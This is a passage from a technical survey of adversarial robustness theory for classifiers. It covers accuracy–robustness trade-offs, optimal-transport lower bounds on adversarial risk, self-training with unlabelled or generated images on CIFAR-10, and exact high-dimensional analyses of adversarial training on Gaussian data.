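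A classifier can have a small boundary risk in this model, but not every classifier does. For example, one that uses a single pixel remains vulnerable in any dimension. Under the same condition, adversarial training of a linear classifier achieves a vanishing boundary risk even when W is unknown. Javanmard and Mehrabi also fitted a mixture of low-rank Gaussians to MNIST and computed the best classifier for the fitted model. Its boundary risk vanished as the rank fell relative to the number of pixels. But the test images came from the fitted mixture, so this experiment supports the theory only for Gaussian data.

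### The smallest adversarial risk for any distribution

The split into standard risk and boundary risk holds for every classifier and every distribution. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, bases a training method on this split, with an adjustable weight on each part. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, give a version in which the boundary part does not depend on the labels. Let A be a classifier's standard risk minus the lowest possible standard risk, and let B be the probability that its prediction changes somewhere within distance ε of the input. Its adversarial risk then exceeds the lowest standard risk by at least (A + B)/2 and at most A + B. They also derive a trade-off curve for smooth distributions. A robust classifier must therefore be accurate and keep its boundary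 away from most of the data, and these goals conflict when no classifier can do both.

For two equally common classes, Bhagoji and colleagues found an exact formula for the smallest adversarial risk of any classifier. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof. Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest average cost. In this case, moving a point of one class onto a point of the other costs 0 if their perturbation sets overlap and 1 if they do not. If C is the lowest average cost, then

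smallest adversarial risk = (1 − C)/2

For a finite set of examples, this is a matching problem. Take eight equally likely examples with one feature, and let ε = 1. The positive examples are at 0, 3, 10 and 20, and the negative ones are at 1.5, 4.5, 10.5 and 30. Two perturbation sets overlap when their examples are at most 2 apart, so the overlapping pairs are 0 and 1.5, 3 and 1.5, 3 and 4.5, and 10 and 10.5.

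A classifier cannot be robustly correct on both members of an overlapping pair, because it assigns only one label to a point they share. Matching 0 with 1.5, 3 with 4.5 and 10 with 10.5 gives three separate pairs, so every classifier makes at least three robust errors. Matching the remaining examples, at 20 and 30, has a cost of 1, so C = ¼ and the smallest adversarial risk is ⅜. The König–Egerváry theorem on matchings guarantees that some classifier makes exactly three robust errors.

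The minimum adversarial risk can be positive without any conflict between accuracy and robustness. For example, a classifier can label 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 correctly and make only two robust errors on them, the fewest possible. The examples at 10 and 10.5 do create a conflict, because they are closer than ε and each lies in the other's perturbation set. Labelling both correctly produces two robust errors, while giving both the same label produces one robust error, which is also a standard error. A classifier with perfect standard accuracy therefore has an adversarial risk of at least 50%, and reaching the minimum of 37.5% requires a standard risk of at least 12.5%. On any finite dataset, accuracy and robustness conflict only if examples of different classes lie within ε of each other, whereas the minimum adversarial risk is positive when they lie within 2ε.

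Bhagoji and colleagues ran this matching on 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They concentrated on ℓ₂ attacks because the classes were too far apart under ℓ∞ for an informative bound. Adversarially trained networks had a higher risk than the minimum on the same data, and the difference grew with the radius, especially on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped converging at radii above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the radius needed to reduce every classifier to guessing is much larger on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. The comparison favours the theoretical minimum, though, because the classifier that attains it may fit each of the 4,000 images separately.

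Pydi and Jog report non-zero minimum risks for CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, so no classifier can reach perfect robust accuracy at the radii concerned, even on the training set. The true minimum for the underlying distribution is at least as high as the average minimum over random samples, because a classifier can adapt to each sample. A positive sample minimum is therefore evidence of a limit for the whole distribution, but a minimum of zero may only mean that the sample is too small to contain overlapping pairs.

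### Distances between image classes

In 2020, Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in several image datasets for *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Images of different classes were more than twice the usual attack radius ε apart. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the closest known image, is therefore both accurate and robust on these images. A perturbation of size ε leaves an image within ε of its original position and more than ε from every image of another class.

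Yang and colleagues conclude that there should be no inherent trade-off on these benchmarks. They prove that a locally Lipschitz function, one whose output changes at a limited rate near the data, can be both accurate and robust. In their view, current methods lose accuracy because they fail to enforce this property or because they generalize poorly.

Their measurements rule out an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness on the observed images, but not on the distribution that produced them, as the Gaussian version of the strong-and-weak-feature example shows. In a sample of 50,000 examples from that Gaussian distribution, the closest two from different classes almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while twice the attack radius is 0.12. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore makes no errors on the sample, with or without an attack. Yet on fresh data the most robust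 classifier has a standard risk of 5%, compared with an achievable 0.03%. The sample is so well separated because random points in thousands of dimensions are almost always far apart, even when the two classes overlap.

According to Suggala and colleagues, if the most accurate classifier never changes its answer within ε of any input that can occur, it has both the lowest standard risk and the lowest adversarial risk. This margin condition applies to the whole distribution, so distances in a finite dataset cannot confirm it. However, a single pair of differently labelled images within 2ε of each other would show that the classes are not fully separated.

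### Concentration of measure and human vision

Some researchers have argued that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable for every classifier. Their proofs use concentration of measure, which means that most points in a high-dimensional distribution tend to lie close to any region that is not extremely small.

Suppose one class is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each of 784 directions, and a classifier errs on 1% of it. Gaussian isoperimetry implies that at least half of the class lies within 2.33σ of the region where the classifier errs, and 99% lies within 4.65σ, whatever the region's shape. Two random members of the class are typically about 40σ apart, so a perturbation of roughly an eighth of that distance can cause an error on almost every example.

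Bhagoji and colleagues describe results by Mahloujifar and colleagues and by Dohmatob that extend this reasoning to other distributions with the same expansion property. These theorems apply to any classifier but restrict the distribution, and they have two other limits. They start from a given level of standard error, so they give no bound for a classifier that makes no errors on unperturbed data. They are also informative only above a critical radius. In the Gaussian case with 1% standard error, a perturbation of 0.1σ guarantees only that the adversarial risk is at least about 1.3%. The transport formula has neither limit, but using it requires knowing the distribution.

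The critical radius also depends on the geometry of the data. If the 784 pixels come from 14 hidden features, as in Javanmard and Mehrabi's example, the distance of 2.33 in hidden space corresponds to about 17 in pixel space. The argument then allows much more robustness than when every pixel has noise of the same size.

Suggala and colleagues object that a proof that every accurate classifier must fail at the usual radii would imply that people fail too. Such a proof must either rest on wrong assumptions about images or count perturbations that change what the image shows. Under their narrower definition of an adversarial perturbation, accuracy and robustness do not conflict for any distribution if the reference classifier is the most accurate one possible.

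Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than neural networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore. In their distribution, someone who looked only at the strong feature would be right 95% of the time with or without an attack, but a network that also used the weak features would be more accurate when there was no attack. Suggala and colleagues likewise find that a trade-off returns when the reference classifier, such as a person, is not the most accurate one. Human vision is good evidence against severe impossibility results for images, but it does not rule out that robustness lowers the highest achievable accuracy by a few percentage points.

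### Whether adversarial losses find the most robust classifier

Even with unlimited data, adversarial training minimizes a smooth loss or a hinge loss rather than the adversarial risk. Transport bounds on the best possible result mainly concerned the 0–1 loss, which counts errors, until *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) addressed losses such as cross-entropy. In ordinary classification, driving the average hinge or logistic loss to its minimum over all functions also drives the standard risk to its minimum.

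The substitution is harmless in the simplest Gaussian case, with two classes and linear classifiers without a constant term. Dobriban and colleagues prove that every strictly decreasing loss then leads to the most robust weights. The closed form shows that, among weight vectors of a given length, the worst-case scores differ only in their mean, so the expected value of any decreasing loss is lowest for the vector with the highest mean score.

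Dobriban and colleagues note that convex losses can fail for general classifiers and distributions. For example, suppose both classes have the same distribution on an interval of length ε around zero. The best adversarial risk is 50%, which a constant classifier attains. Now take a function that gives a score of −0.01 at zero and 0.01 everywhere else. The adversary can reach both a positive and a negative score from every input, so the adversarial risk is 100%. Yet the average worst-case hinge loss is 1.01, close to its minimum of 1 over all functions. If 0.01 is replaced with ever smaller positive numbers, the loss approaches its minimum while the adversarial risk stays at 100%.

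The ramp loss, which is not convex, avoids this failure because it gives the faulty function a loss near 1 and a constant classifier with a large score a loss of ½. Convex losses can also avoid it under stronger conditions on the data. Suggala and colleagues prove that a combination of the standard and adversarial logistic losses leads to the most accurate classifier if the margin condition holds and the probability of each label stays a fixed distance away from one half. The failure in the example requires the two classes to be indistinguishable, which the second condition rules out.

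## Whether more training data closes the gap

If a shortage of training examples limits robustness, as Schmidt and colleagues argued, adversarially trained networks should become more robust as their training sets grow. Labelling images is expensive, so in 2019 several groups asked whether unlabelled images would suffice. A robust classifier has to give the same answer everywhere in B(x), and checking this doesn't require the correct label.

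### Self-training in the Gaussian model

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that unlabelled examples are enough in the two-Gaussian model. Their procedure, called self-training, works as follows:

1. Multiply each labelled example by its label and average the results. This gives the weights of an intermediate classifier.
2. Use the intermediate classifier to assign a pseudo-label, +1 or −1, to every unlabelled example.
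3. Multiply each unlabelled example by its pseudo-label and average the results. This gives the final weights.

Self-training works because standard accuracy needs few examples in this model. Suppose n₀ labelled examples are enough for a standard risk of one third. If d is large enough compared with n₀, then n₀ labelled and 288ε²√(dn₀) unlabelled examples give an expected adversarial risk of at most 0.1%. With only labelled examples, 4ε²√(dn₀) are enough for the same bound. Self-training therefore needs a constant factor more inputs, but the number of labels it needs does not grow with the dimension.

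Wrong pseudo-labels weaken the signal in the average. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, they cancel another third that are right, and only a third of the signal remains. To keep the same ratio of signal to noise, the noise must also fall to a third, which takes nine times as many examples.

In the earlier million-dimensional example, a classifier trained on a single labelled example is right 99.4% of the time. When it assigns pseudo-labels to 100 new examples, all of them are correct about half the time. The final classifier then has an adversarial risk of 1%, the same as with 100 true labels. One wrong pseudo-label raises the risk to about 2.4%.

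*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently proved a similar result. Carmon and colleagues also considered unlabelled data in which some examples belong to neither class. If only half of the examples are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many examples in total.

### Unlabelled photographs

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. They trained a network to recognize the ten classes and an eleventh class for everything else, and used its scores to select 50,000 new images per class. An ordinary network then assigned the pseudo-labels. They trained a robust network on the new images and the original training set, 550,000 images in total, using TRADES, the method of Zhang, Yu and colleagues that puts an adjustable weight on robustness. The attack radius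 was 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training | Extra images | Accuracy under attack | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 62.5% | 89.7% |
| Self-training without an adversary | 500,000 | 0% | 96.4% |

The public leaderboard RobustBench, which uses a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack, lists the robust self-trained network at 59.5%. The last row of the table shows that extra data alone does not produce robustness.

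An experiment on SVHN tested more directly whether labels matter. Robust training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% accuracy under attack at radius 4/255. Adding 531,000 more images raised this to 86.0% without their labels and 86.4% with them. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the inputs, as the Gaussian theorem predicts.

The extra images do not have to match the original dataset exactly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) also improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with quickly gathered images from outside its distribution. Carmon and colleagues found essentially no gain in robustness from two common ways of making altered copies of the training images. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) motivates a training method with the Gaussian theorem but uses altered copies as the unlabelled data, because researchers conventionally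 compare methods without extra images. The theorem does not cover this use because it assumes independent new examples.

### A gap that grows while both models improve

Other results for Gaussian data seem to show the opposite. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares adversarial training with standard training on the same sample. It defines the gap as how much higher the adversarially trained model's average loss is on unperturbed test data, so the gap does not measure robustness.

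They use the linear loss −y⟨w,x⟩ and limit every weight to the range from −W to W. Let uⱼ be the average of yᵢxᵢ in coordinate j. Standard training maximizes uⱼwⱼ, so it always chooses W or −W. By the dual-norm formula, adversarial training maximizes

uⱼwⱼ − ε|wⱼ|

If |uⱼ| is larger than ε, the best weight is again W or −W. If |uⱼ| is smaller than ε, the best weight is zero, because any non-zero weight loses more to the adversary than it gains.

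The table gives the expected loss on unperturbed data for one feature with mean 1, noise 2 and W = 1. Lower values are better, and −1 is the best possible.

| Samples n | Standard training | Adversarial, ε = 0.9 | Adversarial, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −0.68 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| 16 | −0.95 | −0.58 | −0.16 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | −0.94 | 0.00 |

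At ε = 0.9, the gap grows until about 24 examples and then closes. The robust model improves throughout, but the standard model improves faster at first. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap grows and then closes whenever ε is smaller than every non-zero coordinate of μ. If all the coordinates equal μ₀, the gap grows at least until n reaches 2 log(1/(1 − ε/μ₀)) × (σ/μ₀)², a bound that tends to infinity as ε approaches μ₀. If ε is larger than every coordinate, the gap grows at every sample size.

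The theorem's proof mistakenly sets wⱼ to −W·sign(uⱼ) when |uⱼ| is smaller than ε. This is the worst choice, since it makes the expression above equal to −W(|uⱼ| + ε). The correct weight is zero, which halves the gap without changing its shape, so the theorem's conclusions about growth still hold.

With the correct weights, the gap tends to W times the sum of the coordinates of μ that are smaller than ε. These are the features the adversary can cancel, and giving them up is the same sacrifice that robustness required with unlimited data. The gap vanishes when every feature is stronger than the attack, so Chen and colleagues' theorem does not support their conclusion that the trade-off is "provably unavoidable" for existing adversarial training.

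The gap in linear loss can grow without a growing gap in errors, because the linear loss keeps falling as scores grow, even on examples already far on the correct side of the boundary. In the million-dimensional example, the gap in loss grows until about 1,400 training examples, but both classifiers have negligible standard risk from 100 onwards. The robust classifier's adversarial risk falls from 99% at 100 examples to 1% at 150.

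Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, found a more extreme mismatch between loss and accuracy. With one feature of mean 1 and noise 1, gradient descent reached a test accuracy of 84.06% at ε = 20, almost the maximum of 84.13%. An attack of this size pushes the weight towards zero from both sides, but steps from a negative weight are longer than steps from a positive one, so the weight is positive more often. The accuracy of a one-feature classifier depends only on that sign. An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 did not behave this way, and Hayes advises caution about generalizing from such simple models. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) also finds that nonlinear losses can behave very differently from the linear loss, which is popular because it gives closed forms.

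### Attacks stronger than the signal

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study the robust model's loss on unperturbed data instead of the gap. With the linear loss, they find three regimes. Under a weak attack, the loss always falls with more data. Under a medium attack, with ε slightly below the signal, it falls, rises, then falls again. Under a strong attack, with ε at or above every coordinate of μ, it eventually starts rising and never falls again.

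The medium regime depends on the mistaken weights, which Min and colleagues reuse. With the correct weights, the loss falls with every added example whenever ε is smaller than every coordinate of μ, as in the ε = 0.9 column above. The loss still rises when the attack is stronger than the signal, as in the ε = 1.5 column. No classifier can do better than guessing under such an attack. A small sample sometimes gives a useful non-zero weight by chance, but a large one reliably gives zero. More data therefore bring the learner closer to the adversarial training solution, which is useless on unperturbed inputs.

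Min and colleagues also prove a result for the 0–1 loss, which does not use these weights. They place one positive and one negative point in each of N columns, at heights μ and −μ, and the classifier chooses a threshold for each column. Suppose ε is greater than 2μ (and at most ½, so that columns do not interact). To be robustly correct on a positive training example, the classifier must move the threshold below the negative point in the same column, which it then misclassifies. Columns without training examples keep their threshold at zero and produce no errors. The standard risk is therefore half the expected fraction of columns in the sample. With 100 columns, it rises from 0.5% after one example to about 32% after 100, and approaches 50% as more are added.

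Here again, differently labelled points lie within ε of each other, so accuracy and robustness must conflict. Some of the simulations also show harm with weaker attacks. For one-dimensional Gaussian data with mean and noise both 1, the standard risk rose and then fell as training data increased, at attack radii between 0.7 and 1. For a support vector machine on two features of mean 1, the hinge loss on test data rose with more training data at a radius of 0.7. So double descent can occur at radii below the signal level, although the theorem for the linear loss does not prove it.

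In the 2021 version of the paper, Min and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations in practice are usually no larger than the signal. They add that published experiments on MNIST show similar non-monotonic behaviour at ordinary perturbation radii.

### Generated images and scaling laws

Later experiments on CIFAR-10 replaced collected photographs with images from generative models. By 2023, researchers were using up to 50 million of these images, and Wang and colleagues had reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. Peng and colleagues raised this to 71.07% by changing the network's architecture. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 74% with 300 million generated images. That may no longer be the record, though in April 2026 *Auto-ART* (2026) still described the 70.69% model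 as the state of the art.

To separate the effects of data and model size, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images, using each image only once. They fitted the test loss with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones statistically. With the least realistic images, the best use of ten times more computing power was to increase the number of images 1.9-fold and spend the rest on a larger network. With one of the best generators, the optimal increase was 2.7-fold.

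The fitted curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used for the 74% model, though such a long extrapolation is uncertain. They found a possible reason for the plateau in a small study, where people also disagreed with the original label on about 10% of the attacked images because the attack had changed what the image appeared to show. Suggala and colleagues had left open whether this happens on common datasets at the usual radii. On CIFAR-10 it apparently does, so part of the remaining adversarial risk comes from how that risk is defined, and more data cannot remove it.

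### What the gains imply for the Gaussian theory

The CIFAR-10 experiments at the usual radius support the prediction that more data help. They also show no sign that adversarial training loses more accuracy on unperturbed images as data are added. Without extra data, the TRADES network's standard accuracy was about 11 percentage points below that of the ordinary network that Carmon and colleagues trained. With 500,000 extra images for both kinds of training, the gap was about 7 points. The comparison is rough because the TRADES result comes from a different paper. Chen and colleagues' theorem allows the gap to shrink when the attack is weaker than the signal and the sample is large enough.

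Like the 2018 subsampling experiments, these results do not test the √d rate, because the number of pixels stays fixed. The improvement is also more gradual than in the Gaussian model. In the million-dimensional Gaussian example, doubling the sample from 50 to 100 reduces the adversarial risk from nearly 100% to 1%. On CIFAR-10, going from 500,000 extra images to 300 million raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 74%, and part of that gain came from larger networks and better training.

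Generated images also pose a problem for the sample-size explanation. A generator trained only on the original 50,000 images adds no new observations. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers every learning algorithm, including one that fits a generator to the sample and then trains on its output, so generated data cannot overcome the bound in the Gaussian model. If generated images help on CIFAR-10, either the original images contained information that earlier training methods did not use, or the generator's design supplied prior knowledge about images. In either case, the gap was at least partly due to the earlier training methods.

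Distribution-free theorems can't be used to calculate how many more images CIFAR-10 needs. The Rademacher bounds for deep networks are too loose, and guarantees based on VC dimension reflect the hardest distribution rather than any particular dataset. For now, researchers estimate the value of another million images by fitting curves to the results of trained networks.

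## Exact high-dimensional predictions and whether they hold for non-Gaussian data

For a linear classifier on Gaussian data, one can calculate how much extra training examples help instead of fitting a curve to experiments. The calculation works in the proportional regime, where the number of examples n and the dimension d grow to infinity while their ratio n/d stays fixed. The length of the mean vector μ also stays fixed, which keeps the learning problem from becoming trivial or hopeless. This regime lies between those of the 2018 theorems, which concerned samples of about √d examples, and the minimax rate of Dan and colleagues, which applies when examples far outnumber dimensions.

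The sample mean shows why the risk has an exact limit. Let μ have length 1 and let the noise have standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The weights after n examples are w = μ + g/√n, where g is a vector of d independent standard normal variables. Chance makes each entry of g unpredictable, but its squared length divided by d tends to 1. So ‖w‖₂² tends to 1 + d/n, ⟨w,μ⟩ tends to 1, and the standard risk tends to

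Φ( −1/√(1 + d/n) )

This is 24.0% at n/d = 1, 20.7% at n/d = 2 and 15.9% with unlimited data. A Rademacher bound is far less precise here. At n/d = 2, the class ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 has a complexity of about 0.71, and the resulting bound on the risk exceeds 1 for every margin.

### Reducing adversarial training to a few equations

Adversarial training with a hinge or logistic loss has no formula for w. But the closed-form risk depends on w only through ⟨w,μ⟩, ‖w‖₂ and the dual norm ‖w‖∗, so it is enough to find the limits of these three numbers. Two groups did so in 2020: Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, and Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*. Their proofs follow the same steps:

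1. The dual-norm formula removes the adversary, which leaves the average of φ(yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖∗) to minimize.
2. Each score becomes a separate unknown vᵢ, with a multiplier uᵢ that forces vᵢ to equal yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩. The problem is now a minimum over w and v of a maximum over u. With equal noise in every direction, the noise enters only through the term uᵀZw, where Z is an n × d matrix of independent standard normal variables.
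3. A simpler random term, ‖w‖₂⟨g,u⟩ + ‖u‖₂⟨h,w⟩, replaces uᵀZw. Here g and h are normal vectors with n and d entries.
4. In high dimension, sums over the entries of g and h settle at their expected values. What remains is a min-max problem in a few ordinary numbers, which a computer solves quickly.

The third step uses the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which extends an inequality that Yehoram Gordon proved in the 1980s. The theorem guarantees that the original and simplified problems have the same limiting optimum, and the simplified problem also gives the norms of the trained weights. For 800 examples in 400 dimensions, the simplified problem has 1,200 random numbers instead of 320,000. Taheri and colleagues reduce it to eight unknowns for ℓ∞ attacks, while Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi need only three for ℓ₂ attacks on data with equal noise in all directions.

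This argument requires Gaussian data in the third step, where the replacement needs a Gaussian matrix, and in the last conversion from norms to risk, which needs a normally distributed score. It also relies on linear scores, which give the first step its closed form and make the problem convex in w. Without convexity, Gordon's inequality bounds the optimum on one side only. Taheri and colleagues expect extensions to neural networks to be difficult because the inner maximization then has no closed form, and they suggest approximating it with a one-step attack.

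The limits are accurate at moderate size. In Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's simulations with 400 features, results averaged over 100 trials matched their predicted curves almost perfectly.

### The separability threshold and the choice of training radius

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that adversarial training changes behaviour at a sharp threshold in n/d. Some linear classifier is almost certainly robustly correct on the whole training set when n/d is below the threshold, but almost certainly none is when n/d is above it. The table gives the threshold, calculated from their formula, for ℓ₂ attacks when μ has length 1.

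| Training radius ε | Threshold n/d | Examples for d = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.70 | 1,480 |
| 0.25 | 2.32 | 928 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 604 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 288 |

For ℓ₂ attacks below the threshold, the training radius has no effect on standard risk. Gradient descent then approaches the direction with the largest worst-case margin. For weight vectors of length 1, an ℓ₂ adversary reduces every margin by ε, so the best direction is the one ordinary training would have found. This part of the result holds for any dataset that a linear classifier can separate robustly.

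Above the threshold, a larger training radius reduces the standard risk. At n/d = 2, the formulas give a standard risk of 28.2% for every training radius up to 0.33, where separability ends. Beyond that radius, the risk falls towards 20.7%, the risk of the sample mean. The trained weights are a weighted average of the yᵢxᵢ, in which examples with low worst-case scores count most. As the radius grows, the trained weights shrink and all the scores approach zero, so every example ends up counting equally, as in the sample mean. At a radius of about 1.22, the solution becomes zero and adversarial training no longer gives a classifier.

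ℓ∞ attacks produce a more complicated curve. As the training radius grows, standard accuracy first falls while the data remain separable, then rises, and finally falls again. The radius at which the last decline starts depends on n/d. In neither paper did the standard risk rise with more data, unlike the linear-loss results for very strong attacks.

The training radius need not equal the test radius. With n/d = 2 and an ℓ₂ test radius of 0.5, training at any radius up to 0.33 gives an adversarial risk of 46.9%, while training at a radius just below 1.22 gives 37.6%. Taheri and colleagues likewise saw robustness improve steadily with the ℓ₂ training radius. For ℓ∞ attacks, they found a finite best training radius, typically larger than the test radius, and the difference between the two was greatest when data were scarce. The training radius matters less as the amount of data grows. For ℓ₂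 attacks and any training radius up to the length of μ, they prove that the adversarial risk tends to the lowest possible value, which is 30.9% in the example above.

*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* uses the same kind of analysis for a different Gaussian model, in which the inputs form one cloud and a hidden linear rule w⋆ determines the labels. Without label noise, the standard risk is the angle between w and w⋆ divided by 180°, so an angle of 60° gives 33.3%. The shift in the best penalty from ℓ2 towards ℓ1, described earlier, comes from the paper's curves at n/d = 1. Separate curves, which vary n/d at a rescaled radius of 0.2, show that the ℓ1 penalty's advantage against ℓ∞ attacks comes from the boundary risk. Only the ℓ1 penalty makes this risk tend to zero as n/d tends to zero, probably because it leaves few non-zero weights when data are scarce, so the adversary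 can affect the classifier's output through only a few input coordinates.

### Gaussian universality

These predictions would be much more useful if they also held for non-Gaussian data. Gaussian universality is the property that non-Gaussian data give the same limiting error as Gaussian data with the same means and covariances. The central limit theorem makes this plausible for linear classifiers. A linear classifier's score is a sum of contributions from many features, so it is approximately normal even if the individual features are not, provided that the sum isn't dominated by a few of them.

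For ordinary training, universality has been proved for two-layer neural networks in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained. In the proportional regime, such a network has the same limiting errors as a linear classifier on a suitable Gaussian model. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) cites proofs by several groups, including Hu and Lu, and Montanari and Saeed.

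For adversarial training, Taheri and colleagues conjectured universality for all sub-Gaussian data, meaning data whose extreme values are no more common than under some normal distribution. They tested the conjecture in an appendix by replacing the normal noise with noise that is +1 or −1 in each coordinate. With ℓ∞ attacks and a rescaled radius of 1 in both training and testing, the simulated standard and adversarial risks matched the Gaussian curves. They left the proof to future work.

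The later papers do not contain this proof. The 2024 study of regularization defends its Gaussian assumption by citing universality results for high-dimensional linear models in general. Vilucchio and colleagues use the theorems on ordinary training to motivate a Gaussian model with hidden features, then analyse robust training on that model. Universality of the adversarial loss therefore remains a conjecture in all three papers, though it has good numerical support.

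Much of the conjecture might follow from universality theorems for ordinary training. If the weights are restricted to ‖w‖∗ ≤ c for a fixed number c, and the loss φ(t) is replaced with φ(t − εc), the problem is ordinary training with a norm constraint. Since φ never increases with the score, the lowest training loss over all values of c equals the lowest adversarial training loss. A universality theorem that held uniformly over these constraints would therefore carry over to the adversarial training loss, though test risk would need a further argument. ℓ∞ attacks are harder to handle because their dual norm is ℓ1, and an ℓ1 constraint allows weight vectors concentrated on a few features, for which the central limit theorem does not help.

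Even a complete theorem of this kind would apply only to linear classifiers. In the ±1 experiment, the noise has size exactly 1 and the class means shift each feature by only a small amount. A non-linear classifier that knows μ can remove the noise by subtracting a feature's sign from its value, and the small remainder gives the label exactly. If the entries of μ are normal, as in Taheri and colleagues' main simulations, about a third of them are larger than the attack radius, so this classifier also has no robust errors. With Gaussian noise, no classifier can have an adversarial risk below about 35%. The two datasets are interchangeable for linear adversarial training but not for robust classification in general. Schmidt and colleagues' thresholding of binary features relied on the same difference between binary and Gaussian noise.

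Some results about linear classifiers need no universality at all. Vilucchio and colleagues study consistent attacks, perturbations that change the classifier's answer but leave the true score ⟨w⋆,x⟩ unchanged. (This is a stricter version of Suggala and colleagues' requirement that the correct label stay the same.) For any input x, a consistent attack exists exactly when

ε × (distance from w to the nearest multiple of w⋆, in the dual norm) ≥ |⟨w,x⟩|

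This condition is purely geometric and holds for every data distribution. Turning it into a probability requires the distribution of ⟨w,x⟩, for which Vilucchio and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 dimensions and a typical length of 1, and w has a correlation of 0.5 with w⋆. An ℓ₂ perturbation of length 0.01 then succeeds on 61% of inputs.

### Perfect accuracy after training on hopeless attacks

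The oscillating weight described in the previous section is a reason not to read too much into Gaussian results, even where the calculations are exact. Hayes concludes that, on Gaussian data, a linear classifier trained against an arbitrarily strong adversary can reach perfect standard accuracy.

With the linear loss, each step of gradient descent changes a weight wⱼ on average by

η(μⱼ − ε·sign(wⱼ))

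where η is the step size. In Hayes's example, μⱼ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = ½, so a positive weight falls by 0.25 per step, while a negative one rises by 1.25. From just above zero the weight therefore dips below zero once, jumps up, and takes four more steps down before it is back where it started. It is negative at one step in six, so stopping at a random step gives the best one-feature classifier five times out of six.

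In the long run, the upward and downward movements must balance, so the weight is positive a fraction ½(1 + μⱼ/ε) of the time, which is 52.5% at ε = 20μⱼ. The 84.06% accuracy that Hayes reports for this radius therefore comes from stopping at a favourable step. Stopping at an unfavourable step would give about 16%, and the average over all steps is about 52%.

The result depends less on chance when there are more features. With 100 features of mean 1 and noise 1, Hayes found perfect test accuracy at radii up to 4 for the linear, hinge and cross-entropy losses. At a radius of 10, the linear and cross-entropy losses averaged 80–90% accuracy, while accuracy under the hinge loss fluctuated between 0% and 100% during training. "Arbitrarily strong" therefore holds only in the sense that positive weights always remain somewhat more likely than negative ones.

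Hayes trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a 10-step attack. At radii of 127/255 and 255/255, test accuracy never rose above 10%, which is what random guessing achieves with ten classes. Even at the smaller radius, an adversary can turn almost any image a uniform grey, so guessing is the correct solution to the training problem.

Guessing is also the correct solution in the Gaussian case, where the training loss is lowest when every weight is zero. The linear classifier scores well only because gradient descent with a fixed step size never converges to zero weights, and because accuracy depends on the direction of the weights, not their size. Hayes does not claim that the resulting classifier is robust, and no classifier can be robust at these radii. The counterexample does not invalidate the closed-form risks, but it shows that the standard accuracy of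 a trained linear classifier may reflect the optimizer more than the problem.

### Networks that memorize robustly

Some recent theory replaces the linear classifier with a small neural network. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ask why adversarially trained networks do well on unperturbed test images and perturbed training images, but badly on perturbed test images.

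The construction starts from an accurate but fragile classifier and changes it only near the training data. Within distance ε of a training example, the new classifier outputs that example's label, and everywhere else it matches the original. If examples of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, regions with different labels never overlap, so the new classifier makes no robust errors on the training set. A new test example usually lies outside all the regions, where the classifier is as accurate and as fragile as the original.

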